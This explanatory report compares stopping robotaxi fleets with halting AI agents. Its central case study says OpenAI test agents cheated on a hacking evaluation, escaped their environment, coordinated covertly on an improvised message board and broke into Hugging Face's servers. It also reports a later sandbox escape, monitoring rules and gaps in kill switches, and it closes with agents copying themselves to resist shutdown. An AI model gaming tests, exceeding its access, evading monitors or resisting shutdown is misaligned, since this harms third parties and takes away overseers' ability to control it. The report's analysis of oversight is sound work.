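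A public hearing would be another check. In March 2024, the state's utilities regulator, whose approval Waymo also needed, cleared the company to carry passengers on highways at up to 65 miles per hour. According to The Verge, the regulator turned down a request from Los Angeles's transport department for hearings on disputed facts because it saw no important facts in dispute. The regulator would find it harder to take that view of a restart now.

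### The cost of stopping a useful fleet

Sataua reports Waymo's claim that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. The claimed reduction is 95% for crashes that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars.

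If these figures are right, stopping the cars makes some passengers less safe, because they will travel with human drivers, who crash more often. A regulator that considers only the harm robotaxis do will stop them too readily.

How much harm this does depends on what the passengers do next. Suppose a fleet drives a million freeway miles a week and enters closed lanes twice a week. Human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and the robotaxis have 82% fewer, not counting any in closed lanes. A regulator takes the cars off the freeway for ten weeks. If human drivers take over all ten million miles, they have 10 injury crashes where the robotaxis would have had 1.8. The halt causes 8.2 extra crashes and prevents 20 entries into closed lanes, so it is only worthwhile if each entry has at least a 41% chance of injuring someone. On those assumptions, the regulator should probably let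 the cars stay on the freeway.

| Assumptions | Extra injury crashes from the halt | Risk per incursion that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans drive all the miles, robotaxis have 82% fewer crashes | 8.2 | 41% |
| Humans drive a fifth of the miles, 82% fewer | 1.6 | 8% |
| Humans drive a fifth of the miles, 30% fewer | 0.6 | 3% |

The lower rows may be closer to California's situation. Waymo still serves surface streets, so many passengers can take the same trip in the same kind of car by a slower route, though the table leaves out any crashes on that route. Also, the 82% is for all of Waymo's driving, and most of those 270 million miles probably weren't on freeways, because public freeway rides began only in November 2025 and stopped for part of the spring. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also warned in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software,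 so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove.

Counting all injury crashes equally also understates the danger in a construction zone, where a car at freeway speed could kill several road workers, who don't benefit from the ride. Infobae reports that unions and road workers' associations have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews, where visual communication with a driver often prevents accidents. A 3% chance of such a crash at each incursion is plausible, although 24 incursions without a reported injury suggest that the risk is well below 41%.

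The safety figures are a good argument against suspending the whole service but a much weaker one against barring it from freeways. They also give the DMV a reason to lift the restriction promptly once the software is fixed, because the restriction then has less benefit while its drawbacks continue.

In the meantime, Waymo rides may take longer and cost more than Uber or Lyft rides, Engadget notes. Koopman thinks Waymo's greatest loss is airport trips, which he considers a huge share of the business it could win. He said a Waymo car can still reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, "but it's not a lot of fun".

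## OpenAI's unauthorized agent activity and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of its part in the attack a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out. It then halted parts of its research in July, August and September. OpenAI decided for itself when each halt would begin and end, whereas Waymo needs the DMV's agreement to return to California's freeways.

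### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with more safeguards.

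OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

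The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI thinks they were looking for the solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to such tests.

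The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Accounts date OpenAI's discovery to either 19 or 20 July. On the 19th, an alert led staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. On the 20th, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI then realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

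### The three delays

OpenAI's log of events is detailed enough to estimate all three delays. Times are in UTC.

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agents first take internal data from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Decision | The alert, 12:03 | Staff begin stopping the test, 17:37 | At most 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Halting | 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the research model, 29 July | About 10 days |

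The detection delay was much longer than the attack. It might have been even longer, because the alert on 19 July concerned different agents running on another unreleased model. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI anyway, since it had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

The decision delay is an upper limit, because the log doesn't show when someone gave the order. Five and a half hours is much shorter than the DMV's six days in November, but agents can do a lot in that time. Less than three hours after the alert, the agents had read 956 stored passwords, access keys and other secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which staff deleted eight hours later.

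Ten days is the longest reasonable estimate of the halting delay. By 20 July OpenAI had blocked anyone from starting ExploitGym again, so most of the danger had probably passed within a day or so. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but six days later they found one more version still in use, which showed that OpenAI had lost track of what it was running.

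### Earlier chances to stop

OpenAI could have stopped its ExploitGym test much sooner. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym permanently 22 days after the alert.

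Staff could easily have made this mistake because, in a hacking test, an agent that probes a network looks much like an agent doing its job. OpenAI also often ran several fast evaluations at once, and employees struggled to keep up with the data, according to a Reuters report relayed by Shepparton News.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired the weakness it had found and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents had been communicating with one another.

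By the early hours of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by another route. Waymo's first fix for construction zones failed in much the same way. Both operators had fixed the fault they knew about and treated the problem as solved.

Letting the activity continue also had a harmful effect on training. OpenAI had been training the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed. Its later review found that agents had learned to improvise such channels in training, and that training had then reinforced the habit. The harm from a late stop may therefore include what the next agents learn, which the simple formula of instances, actions and minutes omits.

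### How the agents failed together

The agents shared a model, and their cheating also had a shared cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had time to try almost every other approach, including cheating.

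The agents then recruited one another, and over 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. At least one agent declined to take part, according to an excerpt quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Robotaxis that misread the same cones make the same mistake separately, whereas a correlated failure in an agent fleet can begin with a single instance and spread through conversation.

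Shutting down individual agents would have done little once many agents were using the board. METR describes how the agent that started the main board, running low on budget, handed its notes to a new agent with the same task, which then directed work by hundreds of others. OpenAI could have achieved more by cutting off the board, but it had already erased one in early July, and the agents built another within days.

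Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If staff had noticed in the first hour, they would have had to stop a few dozen agents instead of 1,200.

The largest single drop in activity may have been an accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, some 21 hours after the first breach, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. All eleven that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an external process probably killed them unexpectedly. If so, much of the attack was halted before either company had decided to stop it.

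### What Hugging Face could stop for itself

Hugging Face locked the agents out of its own systems on 13 July. It closed the weaknesses they had used, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove the agents from a customer's workspace they were using as a base. Agents were still downloading source code at 00:54 on 13 July, so the lockout came between 44 and 67 hours after the first breach.

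Those hours fell mostly on a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents kept running after the lockout. METR found that some noticed their credentials had stopped working. One considered creating a new credential but decided to wait. Another thought the error message meant the service was overloaded and planned to wait until it recovered. If Hugging Face had restored the same access a day later, the agents might have carried on.

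Only OpenAI could end the runs, block new ones and lock up the models. Hugging Face couldn't ask it to, because it didn't know whose agents they were. A firefighter behind a stalled robotaxi can see which company to call, but Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 events didn't identify the company behind the agents. Hugging Face was in contact with OpenAI on 17 July, but neither knew that the agents were OpenAI's. Two more days passed before OpenAI's alert. The attack was already over, so the delay did little harm, but it would have done a great deal if the agents had still been inside Hugging Face's systems.

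Hugging Face also tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards unexpectedly blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. A victim may therefore depend on an AI company's cooperation even to understand what has happened.

### The Australian Medicare portal

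An OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. A hearing followed in October.

The notice came 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it. The government could have reset accounts or taken the portal offline without OpenAI's help, but only after someone noticed the problem. Hugging Face runs its own AI-assisted detection and caught its intruder within three days. A public agency with weaker detection might have to rely on the operator to report the access.

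Even after being notified, a victim can protect only its own system. OpenAI is better placed to find out whether the same agent is still running, what it copied and whether others have tried the same thing. Notifying the victim involves a separate delay from the three that come before a stop. An operator can halt an agent promptly, but until it notifies the victim, the victim may still have a password that other people could use.

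OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), an October Reuters report in The Straits Times.

### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI made its first halts in response to the attack. In an August post, it wrote that it had immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters for certain runs, including those that could execute code. On 25 July it also stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it.

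On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, so it often acts as an agent while it trains. OpenAI wanted time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluation.

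This pause was partly a precaution, because OpenAI had decided on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Altman's statement describes a judgement that outsiders had no way to check, not a published threshold. OpenAI also described the two-week pause in the past tense when announcing it, so outsiders could not have verified at the time that training had really stopped.

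Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at first took a different position, saying on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. But by the end of the month it had announced a halt to its external cyber evaluations. This was narrower than OpenAI's pause because it halted the kind of work most likely to go wrong and let other training continue. Anthropic suspended one function, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways, and it chose that function itself.

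### A rule for the next alarm

OpenAI's monitoring software reads the models' written reasoning and their actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page a responder at any hour. Under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, the safety, security and research teams must pause the run immediately if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

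On 27 June, staff saw something odd and let the run continue. Now they have to show that anything odd is harmless. Detection and decision are each allowed half an hour, so together they should take no more than an hour, compared with more than eight days in July.

A large fleet can still do a lot of harm in an hour. If 700 agents each took one harmful action a minute, they would complete 42,000 before anyone paused them. OpenAI is therefore working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. It is also building a tool to halt all tests or all agents of a certain type across the company. As of August, neither was finished. If the tool works, staff should be able to choose more quickly how much to stop.

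The rule will work only if there are few false alarms. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. If each of the 20 false alarms takes half an hour to check, the team spends ten hours a day on them. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 100, the team needs 100 hours. It would have to pause a lot of harmless work, hire more people or dismiss alerts too quickly. Waymo's remote assistants faced a similar overload during the blackout.

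Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the rule applies when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. OpenAI later extended it to all tool use by Astra. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the covered models.

OpenAI claims the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote very openly about what they were doing. But Shepparton News mentions early research suggesting that a model's written reasoning may not reveal a plan to break rules. The monitor also checks actions, which should help if a future model's reasoning reveals less.

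### The eleven days from 20 September

The August improvements did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and suspended training of its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

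This pause was the closest OpenAI came to a fleet suspension in 2026. It covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models, so it also affected models that had not caused the incident. Customers could apparently continue to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI therefore acted like a robotaxi company that parks its test cars but keeps its taxis running, which makes sense if the taxis have safeguards that the test cars lack.

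Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they should have been isolated from. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, also describes a move to offline environments for training and testing.

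This is better evidence than a quiet period like the one before Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again, because a determined attempt to break a system can reveal in days weaknesses that might otherwise take months to appear. But a more capable model might find weaknesses that OpenAI's agents could not, so OpenAI would need to repeat the exercise with each new model.

In a statement in The Tribune, the company said it had found no easy way during the exercise for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would catch. Accepting the easy routes is reasonable only if the monitors work and someone can stop the agents in time.

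OpenAI set the conditions for the restart, ran the tests and judged the results. It announced this three weeks after training had resumed, too late for any objection to affect the decision.

### What outside investigators could check

The METR investigation is the best outside evidence about the July attack. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' runs. They estimate that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. When the researchers complained about gaps in the first set of data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

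The investigation barely covered stopping the agents. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded OpenAI's response, safeguards and planned fixes, as well as the later attack on its own systems. Nobody from outside has publicly examined why staff let the June run continue or why one version of the model stayed in use until 29 July. The delays calculated above are based mostly on OpenAI's own log.

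OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR writes that the company removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. It also admits that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators in affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redactions. The researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

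OpenAI published several facts that make it look bad, including the decision of 27 June. That compares well with Cruise's incomplete disclosure to the DMV. But the DMV could check Cruise's account against another agency's information, while Hugging Face can confirm what happened on its own servers but has no independent record of what happened inside OpenAI.

The LessWrong commenter criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents. METR, which has been more diplomatic, wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR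 urges independent root cause investigations*.

METR and Redwood published a further review on 22 October, based on a pilot earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

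## How AI agents are halted, and where they differ from cars

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI blocked a single test, withdrew a research model and suspended its internal use of frontier models. Each stop acted on a different layer of the system, and the layer determines who can order a stop, how many harmless agents are halted too, and what keeps running afterwards.

### Five layers

| What someone halts | Who can do it | What else stops | What may keep running |
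|---|---|---|---|
| One run | The user, or the company running the harness | Only that agent's task | Its sub-agents, and programs it has started or scheduled |
| An orchestrator and its sub-agents | The company running the harness | The whole job, including the parts that were going well | Sub-agents that miss the signal |
| An account or its credentials | The service that issued them, or the customer's administrator | Every person and program using the same credentials | The agent itself, on any other service it can reach |
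| A model version | The provider | Every customer's agents on that version | Agents that switch to another model, and downloaded copies |
| The servers | The company that runs them | Everything else on those servers | Agents on other servers |

Ending a single run stops the loop in which the model chooses its next action, but it doesn't cancel anything already under way. If the agent has scheduled a program for midnight, the computer will still run it.

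Outsiders usually have to stop an agent by cancelling the credentials it uses. A database administrator can cancel a password without knowing whose agent is using it, as Hugging Face did in July. The side effects depend on who else uses the password. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work through accounts shared by several users. Cancelling such an account could lock out payroll staff, for example, along with the agent.

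Changing a permission also has no effect until something checks it. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a purchasing agent has authority to spend $20,000 and negotiates with a supplier for several days. Its owner realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues recommend checking again before every action that needs special permission.

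A model's provider can halt every agent that uses it by refusing their requests. This comes closest to suspending a robotaxi fleet, because one company can stop thousands of customers' agents at once. It is also as indiscriminate, because a hospital's scheduling agent would stop along with whichever agent had misbehaved. Some agents might carry on, with the same tools and passwords, because a customer can set up the harness to switch to another company's model when the first stops responding.

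Turning off the servers is the surest way to stop what runs on them, but those servers may also hold the monitoring software and the activity logs that investigators will want. After a serious fault, an operator will usually need to end the runs to prevent new decisions and, at the same time, cancel the credentials to disable much of what the runs left behind.

### Recursive shutdown, lifespans and caps

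An orchestrator can stop while its sub-agents keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues propose three controls. With recursive shutdown, an orchestrator signals its sub-agents to shut down when it does. A time-limited lifespan makes each agent stop after a set period, even if no signal arrives. Caps limit how many sub-agents can run at once, how often they can send requests and how much computing power they can use.

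Suppose an orchestrator starts ten sub-agents and each of those starts ten more, which makes 111 agents in all. Someone halts the orchestrator, but the signal doesn't reach one of its sub-agents. That sub-agent and the ten below it keep running. If each takes ten actions a minute and nobody notices for eight hours, the eleven agents complete 52,800 actions. If each agent had a 30-minute lifespan, they would complete at most 3,300.

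Each control has a gap. Recursive shutdown fails if the orchestrator has crashed and can't pass on the signal. Having the platform keep its own record of which agent started which, and stop them all itself, would be safer. A lifespan achieves little if an agent that is about to expire can start a replacement with a fresh 30 minutes, so sub-agents should inherit their parent's deadline. A cap of 120 agents leaves room for only nine more before the halt, but for 109 more once a hundred have stopped, so the platform has to block new agents as part of the halt.

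Lifespans can also cut off useful jobs, because some take days. The operator could let agents extend their lifespans by contacting a central server, but a server failure could then halt all of them, as it can with robotaxis that stop when they lose contact.

### What happens in 30 seconds

Suppose an order to halt takes 30 seconds to take effect. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 335 metres in that time. A fleet of 1,000 agents, each taking ten actions a minute, completes 5,000 actions:

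1,000 × 10 × 0.5 = 5,000

The comparison makes the agents look a little worse than it should, because 1,000 robotaxis would cover 335 kilometres in total. The number of actions also doesn't measure harm. The car could kill someone within 335 metres, while the 5,000 actions might all be file reads. But an agent can also write a short program that deletes a million records and run it as a single action.

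The clean-up differs more clearly. People at the scene can see where a car has stopped and what it has hit. The 5,000 actions may involve 1,000 accounts, and at two minutes per action, one person would need 167 hours to check them, or about four weeks of full-time work. Even if only 50 did harm, somebody has to find them among the others.

Operators can reduce the damage without halting agents any faster. Reid and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which set hard limits on how quickly each agent can act and how much computing power it can use in total. A limit of two actions a minute would cut the 5,000 actions to 1,000. Like a speed limit, it would also slow agents that are doing nothing wrong.

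### Halting halfway through a payment

A robotaxi parked at the kerb is usually in a safe state, but an agent in the middle of a payment may have no safe state to stop in. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's $8,000 invoice in three steps. It sets aside the money in the company's budget, tells the bank to pay, and marks the invoice as paid.

| The agent halts after | What the company's records show | What can go wrong next |
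|---|---|---|
| Setting aside the money | Invoice unpaid, $8,000 reserved | The supplier waits, and nobody else can spend the money |
| Telling the bank to pay | Invoice unpaid, although the money may have gone | Someone pays a second time |
| Marking the invoice as paid | Invoice paid | Nothing, if the bank made the payment |

The worst moment to halt the agent is after it has sent the payment instruction but before the bank replies. Nobody at the company then knows whether the payment went through, so somebody has to ask the bank. Paying again without checking could cost another $8,000, and marking the invoice as paid could leave the supplier unpaid.

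Databases offer a partial solution. A program can group several changes into a transaction, which the database either completes in full or undoes. If an agent crashes halfway through moving customers' balances from one table to another, the database restores the original balances. But the transaction covers only that database, so it can't undo an email or a payment to another bank. A paused agent can also leave a transaction open, which may stop other programs from changing the same records, much as a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane blocks the cars behind it.

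The operator could let agents finish their current step before halting. This makes sense if the agents are working properly and the reason for the halt lies elsewhere, but if an agent is at fault, the step it finishes may be the harmful one. Similarly, Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to reach a safe state.

### Kill switches and rollbacks

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that two traditional remedies, kill switches and rollbacks, may fail for agents. In their account, a kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur. Someone has to predict and specify those events, but agents often work in situations that nobody predicted. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may be impossible after an irreversible action. They criticize the European Union's AI Act for naively assuming that halting or reversing an agent's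 actions is technically feasible. The Act calls for a stop button, or something similar, that brings high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state".

One of their examples shows how hard it is to choose a trigger, although they don't use it for this purpose. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. An improved version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. No single discount was an emergency, so a kill switch set for a particular disaster might never have been triggered.

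The argument about triggers is strongest against an automatic switch that responds to a list of specific events. A person can press a button without having predicted the fault, as long as somebody notices it. Some automatic triggers also need little prediction, such as a rule that halts the agent once the business has lost $200, whether the loss comes from discounts, fraud or live fish. But such a rule catches only harm that affects a number somebody is measuring, and an agent that leaks private data may stay within all its limits.

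The controls that Reid and colleagues recommend partly solve the problem with rollbacks. Staff can use detailed logs to find what they have to undo. Staged permissions give an agent narrow authority for each task and require a person's approval for actions with large consequences. A clearance period delays an action, which keeps it reversible for a while.

Suppose an agent makes ten payments a minute, and each is held for an hour before the money moves. If staff notice a fault after 40 minutes, they can cancel all 400 payments. If they notice after three hours, they can cancel the last 600 of 1,800 but will have to ask the recipients to return the other 1,200.

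Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main benefit of agents, their ability to work by themselves. That is a fair objection to frequent approvals but a weaker one to logs and delays, because most payments to suppliers can wait an hour. Some actions allow neither delay nor reversal. Nobody can make a published secret private again, so the operator has to keep the agent from getting access to it. The argument in *Regulating AI Agents* is therefore convincing for irreversible actions and less so for ordinary office work, where people can correct most mistakes at some expense.

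### People who supervise agents

Staged permissions depend on people checking requests carefully. If 1,000 agents each request approval once an hour and a proper check takes two minutes, the company needs 34 people who do nothing else. At five seconds per check, two people are enough. When Waymo's remote assistants had too many requests, cars visibly piled up in the street. Overloaded approvers of agent requests can instead say yes to everything, and nobody notices a problem for a while.

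For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with them, watching them run and reviewing the results. Some took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. The researchers concluded that developers choose efficient over perfect oversight.

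The sample was only 17 developers, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. But most of the developers were experienced programmers who used agents every day, so people with less expertise would probably find supervision harder. It is encouraging that developers set limits beforehand, because limits still apply when nobody is watching the agent.

Supervising an agent may also make people worse at supervising. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users click through so many requests that they stop reading them, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Over time, supervisors who no longer do the work lose the skills they need to take over. Bainbridge called this the "irony of automation" in 1983.

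Their position paper gathers evidence for one side, and much of that evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbots. Its evidence on coding agents comes partly from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings. Still, the mechanism is plausible and has a long history in other fields.

Several remedies account for the limits of human supervisors' attention. Mitchell and colleagues would rotate supervisors and train them to recognize fatigue. Reid and colleagues would cap the number of reviews per person and pause low-priority agents when the load exceeds the cap, much as Zoox takes robotaxis out of service when its remote staff are too busy. Reid and colleagues would also add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If a company plants 50 bad requests and its staff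 approve 30 of them, the test shows that reviewers missed most of the errors they were supposed to stop.

Attentive people can also err by correcting agents when they should stop them. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies work together. In 2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Each agent wasted more than eight hours before a person ended the search.

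### Whose agent is it?

A robotaxi has a number plate and is in only one place at a time, whereas an agent has no plate and can work on several companies' computers at once. The administrator of one of those computers may see only an internet address, which could belong to a rented server, and an account name, which could be stolen.

Reid and colleagues want each running agent to have its own lasting identifier, tied to a named person or organisation responsible for it. An identifier shared by all copies of a model would be much less useful, because staff couldn't tell which copy to stop. Existing technology can provide individual identifiers within a single company. On the open internet, an agent can include its identifier in each web request, but nobody has the authority to make all agents do so. People who run agents on their own computers can leave the identifier out.

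Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows the scale of the problem. It had more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person.

Number plates work partly because police can stop a car that has none. A bank could refuse requests from agents without identifiers, but an agent without one might pose as a human customer. Withdrawing an identifier is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to tell every service that it is no longer valid. Identifiers can expire quickly instead, but this doesn't suit agents that run for months.

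### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in the United States raised the question of whether agents were involved. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* reports that Microsoft's email and office services failed for nearly 24 hours from 12 November, although WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) dates the failure to the 11th. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network halted departures nationwide for about four hours. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on the 16th, as did Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency's classified network on the 17th.

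On 18 November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). At the same hearing, an FBI official said the bureau had seen no malicious activity, according to Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*.

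Not everyone accepted this. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that many people were worried about rogue agents. In the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how companies could rule out a cyberattack before they knew the cause. Herbert Lin of Stanford wondered whether there was "some common agent behind all of them", but thought it very unlikely. He may have meant only a common cause, but readers could easily think he meant an AI agent.

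*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) gives a milder explanation than its headline suggests. AI tools had found so many weaknesses in software that organisations overloaded their own systems by installing a large number of fixes at once. Senator Mark Warner gave much the same explanation, as Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*.

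The claim that AI caused the outages could mean several things, and each calls for a different response. If AI tools found flaws and staff hurried to fix them, no agent has to stop, and the remedy is more careful patching. If a company's own agent installed a faulty patch, the company can halt the agent. If someone else's agent broke in, the victim can lock it out, but only whoever controls the agent or the computers it runs on can halt it.

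The public evidence best supports hurried patching as the cause. That would also explain why the outages came so close together, since many organisations were under the same pressure. But it doesn't fit every case equally well. Microsoft's defect came from a network fix the company had started installing in the summer, according to WSOC-TV, and officials still didn't know the root cause of the air traffic failure.

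The official statements also don't rule out a mistake by a company's own agent, such as installing a bad patch, because that would be neither an attack nor malicious activity. However, the Transportation Secretary said that the aviation agency's new AI tool played no role in its failure, and nothing public suggests that an agent caused any of the other failures.

The aviation agency paused the installation of certain routers while it investigated, Fox 5 DC reports. It could do this without knowing the root cause because it controlled the installations. Nobody could have ordered a suspected AI agent to halt, because nobody knew whether one existed or who ran it. The cause of the Wuhan failure was also unclear, but everyone could see that the cars belonged to Apollo Go.

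### One company in control, or none

Robotaxi rules assume that one company controls the whole fleet, which is only sometimes true of AI agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs all the agents, shared environments such as marketplaces where several organisations' agents follow agreed rules, and the open internet. The comparison with robotaxis works best for a single organisation, which can halt every agent it runs. A marketplace can expel an agent but can't stop it from working elsewhere. On the open internet, no central party has the authority to enforce a shutdown.

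When a customer runs the harness on its own computers, the provider can't cancel a password or a scheduled program there. The customer can do both, but can't see whether the same model is misbehaving for other customers. It is as if one company made a taxi's driving decisions while another held the keys. The provider and the customer may have to cooperate to halt such agents fully, and a rule that binds only one of them would leave part of the system running.

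The provider of a downloadable model can do even less. Anyone with a copy can run it, and the company that released it can't recall or update that copy. Waymo, by contrast, could update all its cars itself because it owned them. In November 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source platform for AI agents, against organisations in many industries, the L.A. Times reports. Because ARTEX is open-source, no company can withdraw every copy. If the hackers rent the model that directs their agents, its provider could cut them off, but if they have downloaded it, someone has to stop the agents at the hackers' computers or at the victims' systems.

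Agents may also act against an attempt to stop them, for example by copying themselves to other computers.

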